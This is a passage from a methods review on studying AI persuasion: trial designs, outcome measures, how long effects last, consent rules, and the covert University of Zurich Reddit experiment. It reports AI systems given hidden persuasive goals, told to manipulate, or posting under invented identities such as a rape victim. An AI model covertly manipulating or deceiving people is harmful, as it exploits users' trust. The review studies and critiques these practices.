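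Paid daily sessions also differ from ordinary use. Participants in the DeepMind trial earned $20 an hour plus a bonus, discussed assigned topics and received reminders. Its five sessions total less than two hours of conversation, and those in the four-week trial total roughly two to three and a half hours. Someone who has used an assistant for a year may have talked with it for far longer. In everyday life, people also choose when to return, and memory could increase an assistant's influence by bringing them back more often. A fixed schedule rules out that effect, which makes a trial better for isolating the value of the data but worse for predicting the total influence of an assistant with memory.

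### Encouraging people to switch memory on

A field trial can study people using their own assistants. Researchers usually can't force users to turn memory on or off, but they can randomly invite some of them to turn it on, which is called an encouragement design. After eight weeks, everyone has the same kind of test conversation with their assistant about a randomly chosen issue and rates their opinion on it before and after.

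The valid comparison is between everyone who got the invitation and everyone who didn't. Comparing people who have memory on with people who have it off would be misleading, because they chose their own settings. Suppose 50% of the invited users have memory on at the end, compared with 30% of the others, and the invited group's opinions move 0.1 points more. If the invitation affects opinions only by getting people to switch memory on, the whole difference comes from the extra 20% of users who did so, and the effect on them is 0.1 / 0.20 = 0.5 points.

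Hirano, Imbens and colleagues (2000), in *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design*, explain whose effect this is. They divide people by how they would respond to encouragement:

- **Compliers** would switch memory on if invited, but not otherwise.
- **Always-takers** would have it on either way.
- **Never-takers** would leave it off either way.
- **Defiers** would do the opposite of what the invitation suggests.

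The 0.5 points are the average effect on compliers. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains that researchers can estimate how many compliers there are but can't identify them individually. The estimate would exclude always-takers, who probably include many enthusiastic users with the richest memories, for whom memory may matter most. It would also exclude privacy-minded people who never use memory.

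The estimate assumes there are no defiers, which is doubtful here because a message about memory might remind some people that the feature is on and lead them to turn it off. It also assumes that the invitation affects opinions only through the memory setting. A message that praises how well the assistant will get to know people could raise or lower their trust in it, whatever they do with the setting. Sending the other group an equally long message about an unrelated feature reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

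The flu study shows how badly the second assumption can fail. Randomly chosen doctors received reminders to vaccinate at-risk patients. The reminders raised vaccination from 19.0% to 30.7%, while the share of patients hospitalized fell from 9.2% to 7.8%. Dividing the 1.4-point fall by the 11.7-point rise suggests that the vaccine cut compliers' risk of hospitalization by 12 percentage points, which is more than the 9.2% of patients hospitalized without a reminder. Hirano and colleagues found that the reminder seemed to help patients who would have been vaccinated anyway about as much as it helped compliers, so it may have worked through something other than the vaccine.

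Encouragement also requires a very large sample. If the invitation changes the setting for only 20% of people, the average effect is one-fifth as large, and detecting it takes 25 times as many participants. A gain of 0.43 points would then require about 1.7 million people instead of 68,000, so only a company with a popular assistant could run such a trial.

A company could do better by randomizing access before it releases a new memory feature. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) used random access to an AI assistant for customer service agents at Alibaba to estimate the effect of using it. Agents without access couldn't use the assistant, so there were no always-takers. This estimate still relied on the assumption that access didn't affect agents who ignored the assistant's suggestions. A memory trial with this design would include enthusiasts who would use the feature even without an invitation.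 It would measure the feature's total effect on the people who adopt it, including any effect from talking to the assistant more often.

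## Choosing outcomes and measuring how long effects last

People who use an assistant for weeks may find it more convincing, agree with it more, or do more of what it suggests. These effects can differ, and each may fade at a different rate, so researchers have to decide in advance which one counts as influence and when to measure it.

### Four kinds of outcome

Experiments on persuasion use four main kinds of outcome, listed here from the weakest evidence of influence to the strongest:

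- **Rated persuasiveness:** how convincing the person found the message.
- **Stated opinion:** the person's position on the issue.
- **Stated intention:** what the person says they would do, such as how they would split an imaginary €100 with a charity.
- **Observed choice:** what the person does when the choice costs them money, time or effort.

People can rate a conversation as highly persuasive without changing their minds. Ratings can also only be used to compare one conversation with another. They can't measure a persuasive effect in the sense used here, because the control group has no persuasive conversation to rate.

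In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But donations didn't differ detectably between people who got AI advice, human advice or no advice. The AI and human advisers recommended almost the same amounts on average (£36.70 and £35.90), so there was little reason to expect their groups to differ. The comparison with no advice is more informative, and it suggests that people can find advice convincing without changing their decision.

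### When ratings and opinions disagree

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot personal data from a virtual-reality headset that measured participants' heart rate and pupil size. Twenty-four people wore the headset, and each had four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. The chatbot received the measurements at every turn in two of these conversations. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

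Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. Afterward, the advantage was only 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. Across all the conversations, people's opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's position when it had the measurements, with no clear evidence that this effect differed before and after the disclosure (p = 0.20).

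The opinions don't support the conclusion that disclosure removed most of the chatbot's extra influence, although 24 people are too few to rule it out. The ratings do suggest it, but fatigue or practice could also have lowered the later ratings, because the disclosure always came halfway through.

The 0.57 points equal 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, about 22 times the average personalization gain in the British experiments. The 95% interval runs from 1 to 18 points, so the true effect could be far smaller. Only the version of the chatbot with the measurements was also told to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the study measured the combined effect of the measurements and the instruction. In a pilot test, judges saw emotional adaptation in 99.6% of comparisons when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instruction and 2.8% when it had only the measurements.

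### When opinions and choices disagree

Google DeepMind ran a much larger test of several outcomes at once. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read information cards that favored one option. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. For half of these participants, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics.

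Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after, then had two chances to act. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The other involved money, such as giving up part of a bonus to donate, invest or try the supplement. The organizations and products were invented, but participants didn't learn this until the end.

This table shows where the study detected a difference between the three groups:

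| Topic | Belief strengthened | Belief switched sides | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Health | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Measuring only beliefs would have shown differences on all three topics, but whether actions differed depended on the topic and the action. A "no" in the table doesn't rule out an effect. Some differences also went against the AI. On health, people were less likely to strengthen their belief after talking with the model that wasn't instructed to manipulate than after reading the cards.

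Participants in India were more likely than those elsewhere to make both kinds of commitment on health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Country wasn't randomly assigned, so the pattern could reflect differences in how people answer surveys or in how much the bonus was worth to them.

The two belief measures also discard information because they record only whether someone crosses 50. They count a move from 49 to 51 but not one from 10 to 49. If a newer model moved people further without moving more of them past 50, these measures would not show the growth. Researchers should also report the average change on the full scale.

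*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared effects on attitudes and behavior across 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the study found no evidence that conversations with larger effects on attitudes also had larger effects on behavior. Providing information increased the effect on attitudes, as in the British experiments, but did not detectably increase the effect on behavior. If newer models persuade mainly by supplying more facts, their effects on attitudes could grow while their effects on behavior stay the same.

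### Which outcome to use for growth

For most studies of whether personalization gains grow, the best primary outcome is stated opinion measured on a fine scale. It can register small changes and be compared with a control group and with earlier experiments. Conclusions from these studies should be about opinions. To claim that personal data gives AI growing power over what people *do*, a study needs to observe people's choices and measure them in the same way for every profile and model.

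Studies that measure choices may need only slightly larger samples than studies that measure opinions. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of up to 50 percentage points, compared with the 20 points assumed earlier for opinions. At 50 points, detecting the same gain of 0.43 points would take 424,000 people instead of 68,000. But the effect on petition signing was also larger than the effect on opinions. If personalization increased that effect by 5%, as it did for opinions in the British experiments, the gain would be about 1 percentage point, and detecting it would take about 81,000 people. Whether personalization increases both effects by the same share is unknown.

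A good compromise is to measure every participant's opinions and one real choice they make, and to name the primary outcome in the preregistration. If no primary outcome is named, researchers who measure four outcomes have four opportunities to find growth by chance.

### What remains after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again one month after the first British study. These are the persuasive effects, in points relative to the control group:

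| | Immediately | After one month | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first conversation | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| GPT-4o, second conversation | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| Single written message | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

Retention is the share that remains. The published standard errors give intervals of roughly 24% to 48% for the first conversation and 32% to 52% for the second, so the two results are compatible.

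Earlier evidence suggested that effects could last much longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had about 2,200 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not shrunk two months later. A specific rebuttal of a factual claim may have a longer-lasting effect than an argument about policy, since people keep hearing policy arguments from both sides.

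*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on a later analysis of those conversations, which found that resistance was central among the people most invested in their theory. Some of them dismissed the chatbot as naive for trusting official sources. The average effect can therefore hide people who hardly changed, though this doesn't dispute the finding that the effect lasted. Wardle and colleagues also argue that surveys before and after a conversation are too narrow a measure of persuasion, and that researchers should study longer-term changes, such as how people look for information.

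Other follow-ups are harder to interpret because they are short or small. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether conversations could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Among its 400 participants, 102% of the effect remained after 14 days, but the interval for the change over those two weeks includes a loss of almost half the effect. If an effect decayed steadily to 40% after a month, as in the British results, about 65% would remain after two weeks, so this study can't rule out that rate of decay.

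Two studies of values also differ on how long effects last. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a temporary shift toward personal priorities, while *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found effects still present after 14 to 16 days. The second study followed only 47 people and notes that its follow-up was too short to show how the effects develop over time.

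### Half-lives and plateaus

The simplest model of forgetting is exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same share of its remaining size each day. If a share r remains after t days, the half-life is

half-life = t × ln 2 / (−ln r)

With 40% left after 30 days, the half-life is 30 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 23 days. The two British retention rates, 36% and 42%, imply half-lives of about 20 and 24 days.

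However, one follow-up can't show whether the decay is exponential. Part of the effect might fade quickly while the rest stays for good. For example, retention could fall toward a permanent 38%, with the temporary part halving every six days. Both curves pass through 40% at day 30:

| Days since the conversation | Exponential decay | Fall to a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 81% | 66% |
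| 30 | 40% | 40% |
| 90 | 6% | 38% |
| 180 | 0.4% | 38% |

In the first case, a conversation in June would have almost no influence on a vote in December, but in the second, more than a third of its effect would remain.

A later follow-up suggests a curve between these two. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* recontacted people 5 to 10 months after their conversations, usually after about 10. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), so about 15% of it remained. A half-life of 23 days would have left only about 0.1 points even after 5 months, but 15% is still well below a plateau of 38%. A fast early decline followed by a much slower one would fit both studies, although they used different models and issues.

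### Designing the follow-up

**Measuring how long an effect lasts requires contacting everyone again, including the control group.** Suppose the persuaded group averages 62 right after the conversation and 58 a month later, while the control group rises from 54 to 56 because of the news. The effect has fallen from 8 points to 2, so retention is 25%. Without the control group's second rating, the persuaded group's 58 would be compared with the original 54, and retention would appear to be 4 of 8 points, or 50%.

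The follow-up with human experts contacted everyone in September 2026, so the delay depended on when each person had taken part. If people who waited 10 months show smaller effects than people who waited 5, the cause could be the extra time or a different model, issue or group of recruits. Assigning each person at random to a delay of 7, 30 or 90 days separates the effect of time from these other differences.

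Surveying everyone at days 7, 30 and 90 gives more data, but each survey may remind people of the conversation or their previous answer. One solution is to survey everyone at day 90 but only a random half at days 7 and 30. If the two halves give similar answers at day 90, the earlier surveys probably had little effect on those answers.

**Effects should be measured at three or more times.** A curve that falls to a plateau has three unknowns: the initial effect, the speed of the fall and the height of the plateau. Estimating them takes at least an immediate rating and two later ones. A third later rating lets researchers check whether the curve fits.

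At day 90, the two curves in the table predict remaining effects of 0.5 and 3.2 points for a conversation that initially moved people 8.5 points. About 1,700 people, half of them in the control group, would be enough to detect a 2.7-point difference between the measured effect and either prediction.

**Dropout can bias estimates of how long effects last.** Hackenburg and colleagues calculated how much of the effect lasted using only people who had answered both surveys. This prevents a change in who answers from looking like decay, but the estimate can still be biased if the conversation affects who returns, for instance if people who resented being persuaded ignore the second invitation. Researchers should compare return rates between conditions and check whether people's starting opinions or initial changes of opinion predict who returns. The study of moral values reported that dropout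 was unrelated to gender, but it could still have been related to persuasion.

Filling in a missing rating with the person's starting opinion works well when few ratings are missing, as in the immediate British results, but it works badly a month later. If 70% of people return and retain 40% of the effect, assuming the other 30% have fully reverted to their starting opinion lowers the estimate to 28%. Researchers can use this method as a cautious check, but not for the main estimate of retention.

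### Why lasting persuasion doesn't mean a lasting gain

Everyone in the treatment group of the conspiracy study received arguments tailored to their own evidence. The study can therefore show that the persuasion lasted, but not that the tailoring made it last or added anything after two months. Testing either would require a comparison group that received generic arguments and was measured at every follow-up.

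How much of an effect lasts also doesn't predict how much of its lead over another effect lasts. In the British follow-up, conversations initially had an effect 2.94 points larger than that of a single written message. A month later, both still had effects of about 3 points, but the difference between them had shrunk by 2.84 points to almost nothing. That decline was statistically significant, though the remaining difference is uncertain by nearly 2 points in either direction.

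By contrast, the AI's lead over human experts faded proportionally less than its total effect. The lead fell from 5.6 points initially to 1.5 points at the follow-up, so about 27% of it remained, compared with 15% of the total effect.

The same could happen with personalization. Suppose the generic effect is 8.5 points and the personalized effect is 8.93, giving the British gain of 0.43 points. If 40% of the generic effect remains after a month, the gain depends heavily on how much of the personalized effect remains:

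| Retention of the personalized effect | Personalized effect after a month | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 3.39 | −0.01 |
| 40% | 3.57 | 0.17 |
| 45% | 4.02 | 0.62 |

A two-percentage-point difference in retention is enough to erase the gain from personalization. Arguments that fit a person's existing values might stay with them longer, while a reference to their job might make a message more pleasant without making it memorable. The British supplement reports the gain right after the conversation but doesn't report it at the one-month follow-up.

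Even if both effects fade at the same rate, the smaller gain that remains is much harder to detect. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the gain, so if 40% of the gain remains, the sample must be (1 / 0.40)², or 6.25, times as large. With a standard deviation of 20 points, 424,000 people would have to answer the follow-up instead of 68,000. If 80% return, the study has to start with 530,000. Detecting growth of 0.17 points between two models would take about 1.7 million completed follow-ups.

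These sample sizes may be too small, because starting opinions usually predict a rating next month less well than a rating ten minutes later. If the unexplained spread rises from 20 to 22 points, the required sample grows from 424,000 to about 513,000. A realistic study can measure how long persuasion lasts and detect a large difference in retention between personalized and generic conversations, but it will usually be too small to detect what remains of a personalization gain that began below half a point.

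### When the assistant renews the effect

A single conversation followed by a month without contact is a poor model of an assistant that people use every day. An assistant that remembers someone's doubts about a carbon tax can bring those doubts up again the following week. The effect may then last because repeated conversations renew it, even if the person would not have retained it after just one.

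Renewal can also be mistaken for a growing personalization gain. Suppose people discuss the same issue with an assistant once a week, each personalized conversation adds 0.43 points more than a generic one, and the added influence has a half-life of 23 days. About 81% of it then survives until the next conversation. The gap between the personalized and generic groups would be 0.43 points after the first conversation, 0.78 after the second and 1.28 after the fourth. It would triple by the fourth conversation even though each conversation adds the same amount, and would eventually level off at about 2.2 points.

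This assumes that the effects add up, which they may not. People may stop responding to arguments they have already heard, and Kalla found little effect from eight weeks of covert persuasion. To separate retention from renewal, researchers can give everyone the same first conversation and then randomly assign them to one of four groups for a month:

- no further conversations
- conversations about other topics only
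- further conversations about the issue, without memory
- further conversations about the issue, with memory

The study also needs a control group that never discusses the issue. The first group's effect at day 30 measures retention. The second group shows whether continued contact with the assistant sustains the effect even when the issue never comes up. The third group's lead over the second measures how much repeated arguments renew the effect, and the fourth group's lead over the third measures how much memory adds. A final rating some weeks after all conversations have stopped is needed to test whether the renewed effect lasts longer than the original one.

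People should give these later ratings without the assistant's help. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants used an AI to judge true and false claims over four weeks. In the same sessions, they then judged new claims alone, and their accuracy on these declined from week to week. An assistant can thus keep affecting the answers people give with its help while having little lasting effect on their own judgment, or even weakening it.

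Repeated conversations can also affect aspects of influence in different ways. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analyzed the Talk2AI study, in which 770 Italians each discussed one topic with an AI in four weekly conversations. After every conversation, people rated the strength of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their views, and how human the AI seemed. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a charity.

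People who began with strong convictions rarely moved far from them. Participants' ratings of how human the AI seemed and their reports of changing their opinions varied more from week to week. People who trusted AI more reported changing their opinions more, and the statistical models predicted these reports better than they predicted the imaginary donations. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that conversations may change people's impression of having been influenced before they change lasting beliefs or actions that require a sacrifice.

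The title's claim that AI can persuade *only* susceptible people goes further than this evidence, because people who trust AI may be more willing to credit it with changing their minds. Asking people how much their opinions have changed is closer to asking them to rate persuasiveness than to measuring their opinions. If people reported more change each week while their conviction stayed the same, researchers who used only those reports would wrongly conclude that the AI's influence was growing.

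## What consent and ethics review allow

A trial in which an assistant argues with people for a month and draws on their private chats needs their informed consent. This means that they learn what the study involves, including its risks, and freely agree to take part. An ethics committee, known in the United States as an institutional review board, usually reviews the plan before recruitment starts. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) explains that reviewers check that the risks are as low as possible, that the likely benefits justify the remaining risks, and that anyone could understand the consent form.

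A waiver of consent lets researchers study people without asking first. Under US federal rules, a board can grant one only if the study poses minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, the research couldn't practicably be done without it, and people get relevant information afterward where appropriate. If the research uses identifiable private information, the current rules also require that it couldn't practicably be done with anonymous records. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst lists similar conditions and adds that people must be able to withdraw their data once they learn about the study. For research in a school or a moderated forum, Hurst would also require permission from whoever runs the school or forum.

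Many persuasion studies get consent but withhold some information until a debriefing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants agreed to take part without learning whether their partner was a person or an AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the debriefing revealed who the persuader had been and gave the correct quiz answers. Some studies also mislead participants. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) showed 50 people a response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and explained the deception afterward.

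### How consent changes the results

People who know that someone is trying to persuade them may resist or give the answers they think the researchers want. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* measured the effect of disclosure on 1,500 British adults who talked with the same chatbot. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points with no disclosure and 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI, but only 6.3 points when people also saw its persuasive goal and instructions.

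A consent form that mentions AI probably does little harm to the experiment, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking with a chatbot. Describing the exact purpose could do much more harm, but the disclosure in this study was unusually alarming because it revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal.

If full disclosure also halved a personalization gain of 0.43 points, detecting it would take about 272,000 people instead of 68,000. But the gain may not shrink that much, since the personality-matched ads that Carrella and colleagues tested kept their advantage despite a warning. Awareness can't create a false gain if the personalized and generic groups read the same consent form and are equally unsure whether the assistant has their data.

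Consent also affects who takes part. People willing to share a year of private chats probably trust AI more than those who refuse, and have less to hide. Their gain from personalization may therefore differ from everyone else's.

Researchers can learn something about more reluctant people by randomizing how much they offer for the data. Suppose 20% of people agree for $5, and their average gain is 0.3 points. For $50, 40% agree, and their average gain is 0.5 points. If everyone who would accept $5 would also accept $50, the additional 20% who needed the larger payment have an average gain of 0.7 points. Measuring such differences takes very large samples, and a review board may object to the larger payment. Sen and colleagues list excessive compensation as an ethical problem because it can influence the decision to take part.

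Ethical limits on topics can also reduce the effects of personalization. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*, Behl and Zarbock (2025) avoided controversial and emotional subjects and said this may have weakened their results. They tested GPT-4o on 271 people with messages about nuclear power, government debt, bans on extremist parties and a speed limit on German highways. Average agreement was 3.05 out of 9 after targeted messages and 3.22 after untargeted ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Targeting might help more on emotional subjects, but the study included none for comparison.

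Ethics review doesn't always rule out heated topics. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The researchers warned participants that they would be talking with AI, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland still moved by up to 10 points.

### Disclosing the risks but not the hypothesis

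People can agree to a study without knowing exactly what it tests. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), the researchers told participants in the consent form that they would talk with an AI, that some content might be mildly persuasive, and that some details were being withheld to keep the results valid. At the end, the researchers revealed that the AI had a hidden incentive.

In a study of personalization, it is best for participants to agree in advance to every condition they might be assigned. The consent form can explain that the assistant may see their survey answers, a summary of their past chats, or no information about them, that it may argue for any side of an issue, and that it may be wrong. The researchers then keep only the assignment and the hypothesis secret. Anyone who refuses to share their chats leaves the study before random assignment.

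Researchers can also study hidden persuasion among people who have consented to join a study. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 participants to an ordinary chatbot, an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation, or a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. Secrecy may not explain the difference, because the hidden persuasion chatbot could argue only when the policy came up.

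Researchers can also get permission to use people's own assistants. In CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), 167 people from five US states with close Senate races installed a browser extension approved by Princeton's review board. The extension sent each political question to their ChatGPT account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Memory changed the answers by 0.16 standard deviations more than ChatGPT's normal variation between runs. The changes leaned toward the user's party, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The study measured ChatGPT's answers, not their effect on users. A persuasion trial could use a similar extension to switch memory on or off at random without needing to read anyone's chat history.

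Debriefing is harder when researchers want to know how long an effect lasts. If they correct false claims immediately, the rating a month later will also reflect the correction, but if they wait, people may believe something false for a month. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned people that information might be inaccurate and gave everyone exposed to potentially false claims a corrective debriefing before they left. A retention study could correct any false claims immediately in every group, but reveal the hypothesis and group assignments only after the last follow-up. Limiting the chatbot to accurate arguments would leave fewer false claims to correct.

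Letting participants delete their data can also bias the estimate of a small gain. Suppose the personalized group moves 8.93 points on average, and the 2% who moved most, by an average of 25 points, withdraw their data because the debriefing upset them. The group's average falls to 8.60, which removes about three-quarters of a 0.43-point gain. Nobody asked to withdraw in *Aligning to Illusions*, but with 50 participants, the true withdrawal rate could be as high as 6%. Researchers should report withdrawals by group. They can also let people delete their profile and conversation while keeping an anonymous opinion rating, if the person agrees.

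Past chats also contain details about friends and relatives who haven't consented. Researchers can remove names, health problems and traumatic events before giving the profile to the persuading model. They should filter the same way for every model and report the result as the gain from filtered profiles, which may be smaller than the gain from complete ones.

### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

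The best-known field test of personalized AI persuasion did not ask for consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people award deltas to comments that change their minds. Their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three conditions, to which they randomly assigned posts:

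- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalized:** the models also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had inferred these from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** a version of GPT-4o wrote the comment after further training on comments that had earned deltas.

The generic and personalized conditions both used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For every post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge picked one through a knockout tournament. An account posing as a person then posted the winning reply, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers say they checked every comment for harmful content.

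Some of the accounts used invented personal histories, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counselor. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed their release. Of these, 43% claimed an identity for the writer, 46% referred to the identity of the person addressed or of a group, and 67% did one or both.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024 as one of four studies in a larger project. Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally" challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers knowingly broke that rule. They described the study as approved, but the university said the committee's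 assessments are only recommendations.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the moderators made it public on 26 April 2025. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators objected that the AI had profiled and targeted people without their consent. They also reported that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in the reviewed plan to personalized ones without consulting the ethics committee again. The moderators said they would have refused permission if asked.

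Other critics focused on harm to the forum itself. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if its members suspected they were debating bots. In the same article, a moderator said the moderation team gladly helps researchers who ask first.

The researchers replied that people come to the forum looking for arguments against their views, and that the study's benefits outweighed its low risks. They also argued that people who know about an experiment can't show how they would respond to a hidden manipulator.

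The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. At first it told the moderators that blocking publication would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the findings important. After Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, the researchers apologized and decided not to publish. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that the researchers were responsible. Its ethics committee promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that a University of Zurich colleague shared a message in which one of the researchers described receiving dozens of death threats.

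### What the Reddit results show about personalization

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because people had deleted the rest. These are the shares of comments that earned a delta:

| Condition | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

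The generic comments, which used no personal details, did almost as well as the personalized ones. News reports still often presented the results as evidence that AI persuades people by using their personal details. The Atlantic, for example, reported that personalized arguments seemed to have changed a surprising number of minds and had scored far above nearly all human commenters.

The personalization gain was 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way because each condition had roughly 160 posts. Personal details could have reduced the success rate by two-fifths or raised it by more than half, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about the gain.

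A study would need about 31,000 posts to have 80% power to detect a gain of 1.2 points. The researchers analyzed about 320 posts in the personalized and generic conditions over four months. At that pace, collecting enough posts would take more than 30 years. Testing whether the gain grows would take even longer. The researchers also used only one level of profile and didn't randomly assign posts to different models.

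If personalized comments made people more or less likely to delete their posts, the comparison with generic comments would be biased, and the abstract doesn't break deletions down by condition. Outsiders can't check the comparison because the released comments aren't labeled by condition, as Jaidka and Ahmed found. The missing labels also prevent outsiders from checking whether personalized comments included invented matching identities more often than generic ones did. If they did, part of any gain from personalization would come from lies about the commenter.

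### Rules on political opinions and inferred traits

Swissinfo reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about possible legal violations in the Reddit study, particularly the apparent profiling of users, but had not opened a formal investigation.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions, ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection can cover sensitive facts that someone could infer from other data. A model's guess about a person's politics can therefore count as sensitive even if the person never stated them.

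Researchers need a specific legal exception to use data about sensitive traits such as political affiliation or ethnicity. Explicit consent is the clearest exception. Another covers scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and appropriate safeguards. A third covers information that people have clearly made public themselves. This might include a party that a Reddit user openly names, but the exception is harder to apply to an ethnicity inferred by a model from 100 posts.

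These rules leave room for broad consent. The GDPR's preamble says that people should be able to agree to an area of research when researchers can't fully specify its purpose at the start. Researchers must still collect no more data than they need, which is difficult when the study tests whether more data help. They can justify each added layer of data in the study plan and have software summarize the chats on the participant's device, so that the raw text never leaves it. If participants can edit the summary, they should all do so before random assignment. Otherwise, people in some groups might remove the details that would have made tailoring effective.

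Other laws apply to the message and the chatbot. EU Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisers who target people with personal data to explain the logic they used to select those people, and it bans online targeting based on profiles that use sensitive data. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* notes that this regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots. The regulation could still limit a study that uses a real campaign's ads.

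Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are interacting with a chatbot. The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but that exemption may not cover a study that uses a company's ordinary assistant. Hiding from participants whether they are talking to a human or an AI is therefore legally riskier in the EU than hiding the study's hypothesis.

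### Whether covert experiments are necessary

Supporters of covert studies can reasonably argue that people resist more when they know a chatbot's goal, as the disclosure experiment found, and that real persuaders seldom announce theirs. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that American campaigns already use AI to text voters, and that most states don't require them to say so. A field study can also measure whether people respond at all, whereas paid participants have to keep talking. One firm told CBS News that its texts, over 3 million of them, led to about 35,000 conversations, or one for every 86 texts.

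Critics reply that researchers can learn about these dangers without imposing them on people. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI to be more persuasive than most people. *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments* quotes a statement that the Reddit study failed the people it may have manipulated, the groups its bots impersonated, the forum, and other scientists who depend on public trust. The forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. This is safer but can't show whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

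The case for field evidence is fairly strong when the question is how much total influence a hidden persuader has, although Kalla's experiment shows that researchers can get some of that evidence from people who have joined a study. Consented studies are better for measuring how the personalization gain grows, because researchers can use profiles that participants have checked, measure opinions before and after on a fine scale, assign old and new models at random, and contact people again months later. The British experiments collected about 75,000 persuasive conversations with every participant's consent, while the Zurich team compared about 320 posts. Hurst's requirement that no other method can answer the question therefore rules out a covert study of growth in most cases.

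Studies with consenting participants can measure how much the gain from personalization grows with richer data and with stronger models, any extra growth when both improve, and how long the gain lasts. Their results apply directly only to people who agree to share their data and know that an assistant may use it. These studies can't directly measure the gain among people who would always refuse, or among people who don't suspect that a persuader has a profile of them.

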